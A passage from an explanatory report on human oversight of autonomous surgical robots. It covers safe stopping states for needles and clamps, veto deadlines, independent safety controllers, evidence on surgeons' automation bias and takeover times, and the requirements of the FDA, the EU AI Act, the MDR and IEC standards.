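| Instrument in free space | Stops and holds its position | Keep hold of anything they carry | The surgeon approves a new action |
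| Needle halfway through tissue | Stops driving the needle but yields to the tissue | Keep hold of the needle | The surgeon decides whether to withdraw the needle or push it through |
| Clamp controlling bleeding | Holds its position | Maintain the same grip | Something else controls the bleeding and the surgeon releases the clamp |

In free space, an ordinary category 2 stop is enough. Even cutting the power would probably do little harm if the arm had good brakes. The main risk is the distance the instrument travels before it stops, so it should slow down before it gets close to tissue.

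Stopping safely is harder when a needle is in tissue, because holding still is safe only briefly. STAR fires its needle between breaths. If a veto stops the needle halfway, the next breath moves the bowel while the arm holds the needle rigidly, and the needle may tear its way out. The arm could instead yield to small forces, as a surgeon's hand does. The robot shouldn't decide by itself how to get the needle out, since it can't determine the reason for the veto. Withdrawing the needle is sensible if the stitch was in the wrong place, but pushing it through may do less damage if only the tip is still inside.

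Cutting the power at this point would leave the team to free the needle by hand. *Standardising robotic system setup*, an expert consensus, recommends that staff know how to open an instrument's jaws with a hexagonal key from the sterile set. *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, an international consensus, covers how to remove a robot from a patient quickly. In a controlled removal, the team straightens the instruments, releases them from the tissue and takes them out before detaching the arms.

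If a robot arm is clamping a bleeding vessel, stopping it the wrong way could kill the patient. Under the existing undocking consensus, the surgeon announces which arm is controlling the bleeding, and the team repeats it aloud. That arm stays in place until a hand-held keyhole instrument or open surgery has taken over. The panel did not vote on the order of the steps. *Development of a platform-specific objective assessment tool* includes a hospital protocol with a similar warning to the assistant, and recommends using an arm at the side to control the bleeding, which leaves the team room to work.

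The rule comes from experience with emergencies. *Intraoperative Catastrophes during Robotic Lung Resection* describes seven catastrophic events at one centre, all bleeding from the aorta or from the pulmonary artery or its branches. The surgeons immediately compressed the injury each time, and in five cases had to detach the robot and open the chest. The paper advises keeping a robotic instrument pressed on the bleeding point, and the camera inside, until the chest is open.

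A contract could require the robot to record the spoken announcement as a state. Once the surgeon marks an arm as controlling bleeding, a veto cancels the arm's next movement but never opens its jaws. The mark stays until the surgeon confirms that something else controls the vessel. Software could suggest the mark, but the surgeon should be able to set it with one command, because a camera may not show which instrument is controlling the bleeding.

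Learned policies make the separate rule for jaws especially important. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026), stop methods took over while a robot was holding a bottle. One method made the robot drop the bottle, and another made it keep hold. Both kept the robot from completing the forbidden task, but only the second would be acceptable for a clamp on an artery.

### Deadlines for a moving instrument

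Zabolotnii requires a response deadline but leaves its length to the organisation that uses the contract. Five minutes may be reasonable for a medication order, but a surgical instrument that kept moving at only 2 mm a second would travel 60 cm while it waited that long for an answer.

*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, a paper on kidney surgery from September 2026, gives a more realistic scale. Its robot cuts tumours out of artificial kidneys and aims to leave 6 mm of healthy tissue around them. It cuts at no more than 2 mm a second, so a supervisor has about three seconds to intervene if the tool turns straight towards the tumour:

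*6 mm ÷ 2 mm/s = 3 s.*

The robot removed all eight tumours without cutting into them, but the thinnest part of the margin averaged only 2.17 mm. From that distance, the tool would reach the tumour in about 1.1 seconds, so a deadline based on the planned margin can be almost three times too long. The deadline should be based on the smallest margin the robot is likely to leave, and the supervisor's reaction time and the arm's stopping time must together fit within it.

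Slowing the robot down is one way to gain time. The kidney robot's limit is 60 mm a second in free space, 5 mm a second near tissue and 2 mm a second inside it. Another is to have the robot wait before it asks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends a safe waiting behaviour whenever a human takeover could last longer than the remaining safety margin. If the tool is outside the tissue, a surgeon can spend several minutes on a plan. The contract would then need three time limits:

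- how quickly the robot obeys a veto while moving;
- how long it waits for an approval while stationary;
- how long the safe state stays safe.

The third limit matters most for clamps. An arm can hold a clamp on an artery for hours, but the organ the artery supplies can't go without blood that long. If no surgeon has answered when this limit is reached, the robot should call for more help and keep the clamp closed, because opening it automatically could restart the bleeding.

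A deadline is useful only if the person can decide in time. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that escalation fails when the person lacks context, time or expertise, and that an action may already be under way when control passes. The request to a surgeon should therefore include what the instrument is holding and which movement the robot has interrupted.

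A robot that has reached a safe state may still be unable to finish the task. *Physical AI* distinguishes between removing the immediate danger, restoring the conditions for the task and resuming the task. For example, after a vetoed stitch, the robot may be waiting safely while the edge of the bowel is torn. A new scan and a new plan should come before any restart.

### Enforcing the rule outside the planner

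A written contract constrains a robot only if something enforces it. Zabolotnii calls the six-part tuple a minimum for an implementable policy, not a working enforcement system. If the same program plans the motion and checks the contract, one crash can disable both functions.

The kidney robot has several safeguards that don't depend on its planner. A supervisor can end the motion program without waiting for the planner to reach a convenient point. A watchdog in the software that drives the arms then applies a controlled stop within 2 milliseconds on one arm and 8 on the other. An assistant can also disconnect the cutting current, or switch off the arms' response to outside commands so that they hold the tools still. The main protection against a wrong cut is still the supervisor's approval of each plan. These safeguards are sound for a laboratory, but a surgeon in an emergency should not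 have to rely on two people, one at a computer and one at a power cable, to make the robot safe.

A hospital would do better with one veto button connected to a small safety controller that would block new motion commands, cut the current and keep the jaws at their last safe force. The controller needs power and at least some data on the instrument's state, so it can't be as simple as the ARTS relay. Engineers would have to keep it small enough to test thoroughly and give it its own record of which arm is controlling bleeding.

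It is unsettled how reliable such a controller must be. Industrial standards rate safety functions by reliability, but Eide and Holt leave open whether withdrawing a robot's authority needs such a rating. A surgical veto probably does, since the patient's safety may depend on it. Eide and Holt also warn that false monitoring signals could force a dangerous stop, which is another reason to make holding, rather than powering off, the default response.

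The existing standard for surgical robots, IEC 80601-2-77, is only a starting point. Chinzei (2019), in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77*, describes a draft that required the operator of a teleoperated keyhole robot to monitor it continuously and the robot to stop quickly on request. The draft had no requirements specific to autonomy because its writers wanted more experience first. It allowed assistants and nurses to watch for hazards outside the patient, since the surgeon is looking at the camera image. That is a good argument for giving them a veto as well. A second edition is in draft at ISO.

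Engineers can already test a veto in each situation, whatever the standard eventually requires. Ge and colleagues pressed their stop button ten times at each of four speeds while an arm was moving. Repeating the test with a needle in artificial bowel that moves as it would when a patient breathes, and with a clamp on a tube of flowing liquid, would show whether the robot stops without tearing the bowel or releasing the tube.

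## Do surgeons reject wrong suggestions, and can they take over in time?

Even if a robot obeys a veto immediately, the surgeon must first notice the error and give the command. Surgeons may accept a suggestion they should have rejected. Even a surgeon who sees the error may not act before the instrument reaches the tissue.

### Three in five wrong incisions accepted

In a controlled two-phase experiment by Morais, Godbole and colleagues (2026), 19 surgeons judged mock AI overlays that suggested where to cut on 20 frames from robotic gallbladder operations. According to *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary of the paper in the surgical newsletter STITCHES, they accepted 43 of 71 incorrect overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones, and 65.4% of their judgements were right. These percentages fit a total of 160 correct overlays, which gives the following counts.

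| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overlay | 123 | 37 | 160 |
| Incorrect overlay | 43 | 28 | 71 |
| Total | 166 | 65 | 231 |

The surgeons' review filtered out few of the errors. Overall, 31% of the overlays were wrong, compared with 26% of the ones the surgeons accepted. Someone who accepted every overlay would have been right 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons were. That comparison is a little unfair to the surgeons, because a wrong incision can injure the patient, while rejecting a good suggestion usually only causes a delay. But more than half of their rejections (37 of 65) were of correct overlays.

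The same arithmetic applies to any contract that relies on approval. Suppose a robot's suggestions are wrong one time in twenty, and surgeons accept right and wrong ones at the rates above. The share of approved suggestions that are wrong is then

*0.05 × 0.606 / (0.05 × 0.606 + 0.95 × 0.769) ≈ 4%.*

The approval step would lower the error rate only from 5% to 4%.

Surgeons might do better in a real operation. A still frame doesn't show how the tissue moves or what happened a few seconds earlier, and the surgeon can't pull the tissue aside for a better view. They might also do worse, because a surgeon who has seen a real system be right hundreds of times has more reason to trust it than surgeons had in this experiment, where nearly a third of the overlays were wrong. The experiment had no moving robot, so it tests approval of a plan rather than a veto during motion. In a registered trial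 listed by Syfrah, which is closer to practice, surgeons removing gallbladders can consult two live AI models on a monitor and ask to have them turned off at any point.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* also counts failing to act because the system gave no warning. A surgeon watching a robot is at risk of both errors.

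The gallbladder results are consistent with automation bias but don't prove it, because some frames may have been hard to read. Surgeons guessing at random would have rejected half of the wrong overlays. These surgeons rejected 39%, so they leaned towards accepting, which was partly reasonable because most of the overlays were correct.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues found a stronger effect among 27 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. In surgery, *Do segmentation metrics reflect clinical reality* similarly found that novices tended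 to rate AI overlays of anatomy more leniently.

AI assistance can also improve surgeons' decisions. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, participants watched a short clip of a stomach operation and drew the incision they thought best, then watched it again with AI highlighting and drew a second line. Three experts who had not worked on the AI scored the lines, and scores were higher with the highlighting. Some of the gain may come from seeing each case twice. But this AI identified anatomy and left the incision to the surgeon, whereas the mock AI proposed the incision itself. A contract could give preference to displays that identify anatomy wherever the surgeon is supposed to check the robot's choice.

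Highlighting anatomy may sometimes do harm, though. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* tested whether surgeons could spot real injuries on video. Surgeons certified in keyhole surgery recognised 70.4% of them with an overlay and 84.6% without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper suggests that overlays may distract experts from their usual way of searching an image, which is speculative.

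### From noticing an error to regaining control

The table shows the stages a surgeon goes through when taking over from a robot, using the example of a robot about to clip the main bile duct by mistake.

| Stage | In the example | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The surgeon sees the clip applier heading for an unexpectedly wide tube | Looking elsewhere; trust in the robot |
| Understand | The tube is the main bile duct, and the jaws are about to close | Blood; an unfamiliar view |
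| Decide | Stop now instead of correcting the position | Doubt about whether the robot is right |
| Act | Press the veto button | Busy hands; a button out of reach |
| Regain control | Match the hand controllers to the instrument and withdraw it | Controllers out of line with the instrument |

A veto requires only the stages up to *act*, and a surgeon can stop the robot on suspicion and work out the problem afterwards. With a hold-to-run pedal, the surgeon only has to lift a foot. The surgeon can then wait to regain control for as long as the robot's safe state stays safe. The contract should therefore require the time to stop and the time to take over to be measured separately, and stopping should never depend on the surgeon being ready to steer.

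No published study seems to have timed surgeons taking over from a robot in the middle of an autonomous surgical task. The closest measurement comes from *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 licensed drivers controlled a simulated car from a da Vinci console with parts of a steering wheel attached to its hand controllers. While the car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds, the drivers kept their heads out of the viewer and typed a text message. An alarm then gave them control three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. In two of the four scenarios, the alarm was false and the pedestrian was safely on the pavement.

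Drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to touch the controls in runs without a collision and 2.82 seconds in runs with one. Response speed did not predict who crashed. Drivers' understanding of the situation seems to have mattered more. After each run, they answered questions about the road, the traffic and the cause of the alarm. Those who answered better had significantly fewer collisions in the last two scenarios, but the link was not significant across all four.

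The measured time ends when the driver first moves the wheel or pedals, which is the *act* stage. Most collisions were with the kerb, which means many drivers responded but still failed to regain control. Those runs would count as successes under a contract that specified only "the surgeon takes over within three seconds".

In 2.7 seconds, the kidney robot would cut another 5.4 mm, more than twice the average thickness of its thinnest margins. A surgeon who was already watching should respond faster than someone writing a text message, but a robot that calls a surgeon back from another task has to stop before it calls. Once stopped, it should also allow for slow responses, because drivers take between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing is urgent, according to earlier research that Levendovics and colleagues cite.

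Nagy and Haidegger found few studies of automated surgical tasks that assessed handovers or the quality of the interface in general. If the robot starts a handover, they write, it has to recognise the problem early, request help and give up control safely. If the surgeon starts it, the robot has to yield with as little delay as possible. Reaction time is among the measures they recommend most strongly, and they warn that the surgeon's awareness may decline while the robot works.

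General research on automation supports that warning. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but people become less aware of the situation and do worse when the automation fails. *The digital scalpel*, an article on surgical innovation, describes the same trade-off with autopilots, which made flying safer but left pilots less practised and less alert.

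A low workload score is therefore no evidence that a surgeon is ready to take over. *Evaluation of (Shared) Autonomy in Robot‐Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Surgical Model* (Marinho, Koyama et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which six experienced eye surgeons touched targets inside a model eye with a needle. In one condition the robot moved the light by itself. Median workload, on a questionnaire scale that ends at 20, was 12.4 by hand, 12.0 with teleoperation and 11.5 with the automatic light. The differences were not significant, but individual scores varied widely. One surgeon's fell from 13.5 by hand to 4.0 with the automatic light, and another's rose from 13.0 to 13.7. The experiment included no takeover, so we don't know whether the surgeon with a score of 4.0 would have been slower to respond to a fault.

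### A command when both hands are busy

Surgeons often have an instrument in each hand when they need to give a command. A foot pedal is the usual solution, but Hummel, Burzer and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroClick*, observed three brain operations and saw a pedal slide out of reach under the table. Among the alternatives, gaze commands compete with looking at the patient, voice control interferes with talking to the team and can trigger commands by accident, and a mouthpiece restricts the surgeon's posture.

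Hummel and colleagues let surgeons click their teeth instead. A sensor worn in the ear detects each click, and a mobile app translates the number and timing of clicks into a command. In tests with 12 people, the recogniser achieved a median F1 score of 98.6% on people it had not trained on. (The F1 score combines the share of real clicks it finds with the share of its detections that are real.)

Twenty neurosurgeons then used the clicks to control a microscope while they removed simulated tissue in an operating room. They rated their control over the microscope significantly higher with the clicks than when they asked an assistant. But they finished faster with the assistant, who was always available. Workload, usability and errors did not differ significantly.

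The study did not test a veto. Hummel and colleagues interviewed ten experts beforehand. Eight thought tooth clicks were suitable for starting or stopping a process, but two warned against using them in emergencies and three wanted a way to cancel unintended commands. A veto would also need a different design from a microscope command. Seven of the experts suggested double clicks, but software that distinguishes double from triple clicks has to wait after the second one while the instrument keeps moving, so a single click should be enough for a veto.

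That would cause more false stops, for instance from jaw clenching, which two of the experts named as a possible source of error. A surgeon who clenches in alarm probably wants the robot to stop anyway, but clicks are unsuitable for permitting a cut because they can be involuntary. Like the spoken "stop", clicks could supplement a latched button but not replace it.

### Confirmation, slower motion and alerts

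Requiring surgeons to confirm every step is the simplest way to make them check a robot, but the evidence that this works is poor. The surgeons in the gallbladder experiment gave a verdict on every overlay and still accepted most of the wrong ones. Explanations may not help either. In a study of six radiologists, researchers shifted 30% of an AI's ratings by one category and, in one condition, added heatmaps meant to explain its advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that AI can both mislead and make an error more persuasive.

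Confirmation would work better if surgeons gave their own answer before seeing the robot's. For example, the surgeon marks on the screen where a clip should go, and only then does the robot display its intended position. If software finds the two positions more than, say, 2 mm apart, the robot waits. The surgeon therefore doesn't have to spot the error in a plausible suggestion.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues that offers some indirect evidence for this. Cardiac surgeons rated language models' answers to difficult cases and could revise their ratings after seeing an expert's answer. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way. The independent answer exposed errors they had first accepted. Comparing independent answers won't reveal an error if the surgeon and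 the robot both make it.

Slower motion helps a surgeon who has already seen the problem. At half its cutting speed, the kidney robot would travel only 2.7 mm during a 2.7-second takeover. Slowing down helps much less when the surgeon doesn't recognise the error, since errors in the gallbladder experiment went unrecognised even in still frames. Slowing the whole operation also makes the surgeon watch passively for longer, which people do badly, so the speed limit should apply mainly near tissue the robot could injure.

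Alerts shift part of the monitoring to the robot. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) argues that a supervisor who must decide when to intervene has to watch continuously and predict the robot's next move. The da Vinci research robot in that study requests help when its policy is uncertain. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025), a group of networks estimates uncertainty, and the system returns control to the surgeon in unfamiliar situations.

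However, surgeons who rely on alerts may stop looking for errors that don't trigger one, which is the second form of automation bias. False alerts can also cause harm if they transfer control. In the driving experiment, collisions were most frequent in the scenario with a false alarm and an oncoming car, with no pedestrian to avoid. An alert should therefore put the robot in a safe state and let the surgeon decide whether to take over.

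The software can also monitor the surgeon. *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human-Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement* (2024) describes a robot that drills into the spine and adds drilling force only while the surgeon is concentrating. When the surgeon is distracted, the robot withdraws that force but still prevents the drill from moving sideways. This was safer and more comfortable than full robot or full human control, but only three people tried it.

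More checks also mean more work. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* (Manfredi, Annicchiarico and Gravante, 2026), a review of robotic colonoscopy, reports that automation can reduce manual effort while adding the work of supervising and monitoring the system. *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*, which drew on 22 interviews, lists both workflow disruption and over-reliance among the barriers. Reducing one can worsen the other, because prompts meant to prevent over-reliance interrupt the work.

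The number of prompts depends on what the contract requires the surgeon to confirm. SRT-H makes a decision every three seconds, which is too often for anyone to review each one carefully, but a surgeon could confirm just its eight clips and cuts. At ten seconds each, these confirmations would add at most 80 seconds to the task.

### Drills and minimum performance

General training in AI may not be enough to make physicians reject wrong suggestions. AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, describes 44 physicians who took 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to spot their errors. They then worked through six diagnostic cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors, and the wrong advice influenced them despite the training.

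Practising takeovers is more promising. In the driving experiment, awareness scores rose slightly from one scenario to the next, and there were fewer collisions in the last two. Takeover times did not improve, so practice seems to help people understand the situation rather than react faster. Trainers should therefore vary the fault in drills for surgeons and ask them afterwards what the robot was doing, rather than repeat one alarm and time the response.

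Hospitals can also test whether a drill or a checklist works. Desir, Gopal and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Malfunction Checklist*, randomly assigned 31 surgeons and residents to handle simulated da Vinci faults with or without a checklist of the most common malfunctions. A takeover trial could use the same design, with a robot that works normally but moves toward the wrong tube.

A contract could go further and require surgeons to meet a measured minimum performance before they supervise an autonomous task. They would have to show that they catch errors and can finish the task safely by hand. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes a similar test for trainees, which checks whether their performance persists once the guidance is removed.

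To show with 95% confidence that a surgeon catches at least 95% of wrong suggestions, an examiner could plant 59 errors and require the surgeon to catch all of them. A surgeon who catches 95% of errors would have just under a 5% chance of passing (0.95⁵⁹). If one suggestion in twenty were wrong, the test would require 1,180 suggestions and take more than three hours at ten seconds each. Planting errors more often would shorten the test but teach the surgeon to expect them. A hospital could spread the trials over several simulator sessions and add a few planted errors to routine practice, so that the result reflects the surgeon's everyday supervision.

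## What the FDA and the European Union require

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a supervised-autonomy contract, but both regulate parts of one. US rules mainly cover testing, training and labelling. EU law has the clearest wording on the veto, though that wording doesn't yet apply to surgical robots.

### The FDA's draft guidance

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before selling a robotically assisted surgical device. It appears to be the agency's first formal guidance on the subject, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an insurer's summary. As with all FDA guidance, its recommendations are not binding.

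The 50-page draft covers system stability and latency, control of the instruments' motion and position, software, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training, among other topics (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Several of these would supply evidence for a contract. For example, a manufacturer that has measured latency and position control for the FDA has data to test two assumptions behind the proof of the no-go boundary. Labelling could state the operating domain, and training could include a minimum standard for stopping the robot.

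The draft covers teleoperated, software-controlled devices under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous systems and remote ones, in which the console is outside the patient's operating room, though the FDA says some of its recommendations may be relevant to both. Starting with teleoperation makes sense because most robotic surgery patients are treated with teleoperated systems. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* puts the number of da Vinci operations in 2025 at more than 3.1 million. But Medmarc dates robotic surgery in the US to a 1992 hip replacement in Sacramento, which used ROBODOC, a robot that mills bone by itself and so would fall outside the draft's scope.

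The word "supervision" makes the limit of that scope hard to draw. Suppose a teleoperated robot gains a function that ties a knot while the surgeon watches. The function seems to fall inside the scope because the surgeon supervises it, but also outside because it is autonomous. The FDA would have to sort functions instead of whole devices, as Marano and colleagues recommend. Its older vocabulary has the same weakness. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a page for the public, describes robotic devices as a means for the surgeon to control and move instruments. A discussion paper that FDAnews (2015) reproduced went further and avoided the word "robot" on the grounds that the surgeon guides every device on the market, although the FDA had by then cleared ROBODOC.

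### Binding rules for one type of robot

Without guidance on autonomous functions, the FDA has judged them one device at a time. A manufacturer can show that its robot is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, as the maker of TSolution One did. If nothing comparable exists, the manufacturer can ask the FDA to create a new device type through the De Novo procedure, as the maker of the AquaBeam did. The FDA then writes *special controls* that the device and every later one of the same type must meet. The AquaBeam's special controls require physicians to be trained in overriding its water jet.

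Innolitics' *DEN230025* reproduces the special controls for a more recent type, a miniature robot from Virtual Incision that attaches to the operating table and helps remove part of the bowel. The manufacturer must provide clinical data and test whether users can operate the robot safely. Training must cover shutdown and emergencies, and the manufacturer may sell the robot only to facilities that maintain that training.

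That robot is teleoperated, but the procedure would suit a contract well. The first robot to cut or stitch soft tissue by itself in patients would probably need a De Novo decision, and the FDA could then require a tested stopping time for each state, or a log of who held authority. Every competitor would have to meet the same requirement, so a limit chosen for the first device could be wrong for later ones. A stopping distance that is safe for a needle in bowel may be far too long for scissors beside an artery. The special control should therefore require manufacturers to justify and test a limit suited to the task, without fixing its value.

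Another precedent is machines that measure something such as blood oxygen and adjust the patient's treatment by themselves. In *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, FDA asks manufacturers to consider user testing, training and labelling, and describes hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the real controller treats a simulated patient. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reported that an earlier draft also covered how quickly sensors respond and how their performance changes across the measurement range. The Verona robot's observers have the same problems. The test methods should carry over to surgery better than any time limits would, because staff usually have longer to react to a change in blood oxygen than to a moving blade.

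### The December workshop

On 2 and 3 December 2026, the FDA held a workshop on the systems its draft leaves out. In *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the agency invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to describe their experience so that it could learn how to weigh benefits against risks. The agenda covered terminology, technical considerations, probable benefits and risks, and policy for robots still in development. The FDA is still some way from prescribing guards and deadlines, since it is still discussing terminology.

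RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems and that advances in several fields have accelerated their autonomous capabilities. Lee and colleagues had already counted 49 systems cleared between 2015 and 2023, so the two totals probably use different definitions. Agreeing on definitions would help, because published ratings of bone milling also differ widely.

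Public comments on the draft have mostly concerned the burden on manufacturers. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want narrower cybersecurity requirements, consistency with other FDA guidance, and answers about animal testing and simulation. In a letter of 23 November listed by Targeted News Service, the trade association AdvaMed asked for guidance that is more risk-based and less prescriptive. That request is reasonable for teleoperated robots with a long record in hospitals. For an autonomous function, a rule can avoid prescribing a number and still require the manufacturer to declare one. Testers can then check a specific limit, such as "the arm stops within 2 mm", instead of a vague claim that "the robot stops promptly".

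The question about simulation matters more for autonomous robots than for the devices the draft covers. Animal trials are too small to reveal rare failures, and simulated tissue is still unreliable, so manufacturers need to know how much evidence of each kind the FDA will accept.

Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that surgical robots are among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Medmarc notes that the federal health research agency ARPA-H is offering up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including robots that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels.

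### Generative AI and updates

A robot that runs on a large AI model may also come under a second set of FDA rules, which so far exists only as a discussion paper from August 2026. *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) describes a scheme in which oversight becomes stricter as a device moves from giving information to acting autonomously, and as the harm that a wrong output could do increases. A copilot like the one Wang and colleagues propose would be near the top on both scales whenever it moved an instrument.

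The paper also suggests that AI for patients may need tighter controls than AI for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise errors. However, surgeons in the gallbladder experiment accepted 61% of the wrong incisions, which is a reason not to rely on that difference. A regulator could ask for evidence that the intended users catch errors, whether they are clinicians or patients.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists two further FDA questions that affect a contract. One is about AI agents that take several steps by themselves, and the other is about changes that another company makes to the model underneath a device. The second matters for ArthroCut, the bone-cutting system built on a general vision-language model, because its manufacturer might not control every update. The paper also raises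 the idea of a voluntary file in which the model's developer gives the FDA confidential information that device makers can then refer to. The FDA (2026) took comments until 19 October.

The FDA already has a process for planned updates, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes future changes and the tests they must pass, the FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and changes within the plan need no new submission. SAGES (2025), a society of gastrointestinal surgeons, welcomes such steps because the existing device classes are based on a fixed function and fit poorly with tools whose autonomy varies. Under a contract, such a plan could let a manufacturer retrain the software that tracks tissue. It should not let an update remove the need for a surgeon's approval, for example before the robot fires a needle.

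### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Surgical robots generally need one. Article 14 then requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing it must be able to:

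- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The last item is closer to the veto in a supervised-autonomy contract than anything in the FDA's published rules for surgical robots. Under the Act, stopping alone is not enough, but the manufacturer has to work out what a safe state is. For an arm clamping a bleeding vessel, a contract would define the safe state as holding position with the jaws closed and the current off.

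The right to reverse an output, in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, is poorly suited to surgery because a cut can't be reversed. The surgeon must be able to override the robot before it cuts, so Article 14 supports requiring separate approval for each irreversible step.

The item on automation bias is the weakest of the five. A manufacturer could try to satisfy it with a warning in the manual, although a test with planted errors would be much better evidence that oversight works. Article 26 also requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't say how to measure competence.

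Whether the Act covers a robot's software as AI depends on how engineers built it. The Act's definition of AI requires a system to infer its outputs from its inputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. SRT-H would clearly count as AI, but a bone mill that follows a fixed cutting path might not, even though it has as much authority over the cutter as SRT-H has over the scissors.

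The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. Article 14 does not bind surgical robots in December 2026 under the adopted Act or either proposal.

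### The Medical Device Regulation

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) already applies to surgical robots, with or without AI. It doesn't mention handovers or vetoes, but it does require manufacturers to reduce risks in a fixed order. They must first remove the danger through safe design. If they can't, they add protective measures such as alarms, and then warnings and training. So if a no-go boundary could keep the instrument away from an artery, a manufacturer should not rely on the surgeon to notice the danger and press stop.

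Devices that contain software must also limit the consequences of a single fault as far as possible. A control program that both plans the motion and processes the veto would be hard to defend under that rule.

The AI Act and the MDR are meant to work as one procedure. The AI Act lets a manufacturer put its evidence on human oversight into the technical file that the MDR requires, and the same outside body assesses compliance with both laws. A contract could therefore serve both as part of the risk file and as a description of who oversees what.

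### Stopping and unintended motion in the standards

Laws this general depend on technical standards for detail. IEC 80601-2-77, published in 2019, covers robotically assisted surgical equipment. It supplements IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, which sets the basic rules for emergency stops. If a machine needs an emergency stop, the operator must be able to reach it easily and trigger it with a single action. The machine then stays disabled until someone deliberately takes a different action from the one that stopped it. Stopping must not create a new mechanical hazard or prevent a movement needed to remove the original one.

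TSolution One's latched button follows this pattern. The rule about new hazards also gives a formal basis for keeping a clamp closed during a stop.

The general standard deals with unintended movement partly by requiring controls that nobody can operate by accident. The surgical standard has to apply such rules to a machine designed to press sharp moving parts into a patient. For a teleoperated robot, "unintended" fairly clearly means motion that does not result from the surgeon's hand movements. This definition suits the continuous monitoring that Chinzei describes in the draft standard.

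During an autonomous task, no motion comes from the surgeon's hands, so that meaning of "unintended motion" no longer works. A contract would instead define motion as unintended if it deviates from the approved plan by more than the tolerance, happens in a state that forbids it, or continues after a veto. A test engineer can measure each of these conditions.

The table compares the existing rules with the parts of a contract. The entries for the AI Act show what it will require if it applies to medical devices in its 2024 form.

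| Part of a contract | What regulators and standards ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | FDA draft: direct control or supervision by a qualified practitioner. AI Act: a competent, trained person who oversees the system | Who holds each instrument at each moment |
| Transition | IEC 60601-1: a different, deliberate action before a machine restarts after an emergency stop | Guards and time limits for handovers between surgeon and robot |
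| Veto | IEC 60601-1: one action, no new hazard. AI Act: override, and a halt in a safe state | Which state is safe at each step, and how quickly the robot must reach it |
| Log | AI Act: automatic recording of events | Whether the record includes holders, vetoes and what the display showed |

The FDA and EU rules cover transitions of control between surgeon and robot least. They are written for operations in which one person is in charge throughout, which is true of a da Vinci operated from a single console but not once the robot performs some of the steps itself. The IEC's technical report on autonomy comes closest to covering these transitions, but it is only guidance.

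### What a log could prove after an injury

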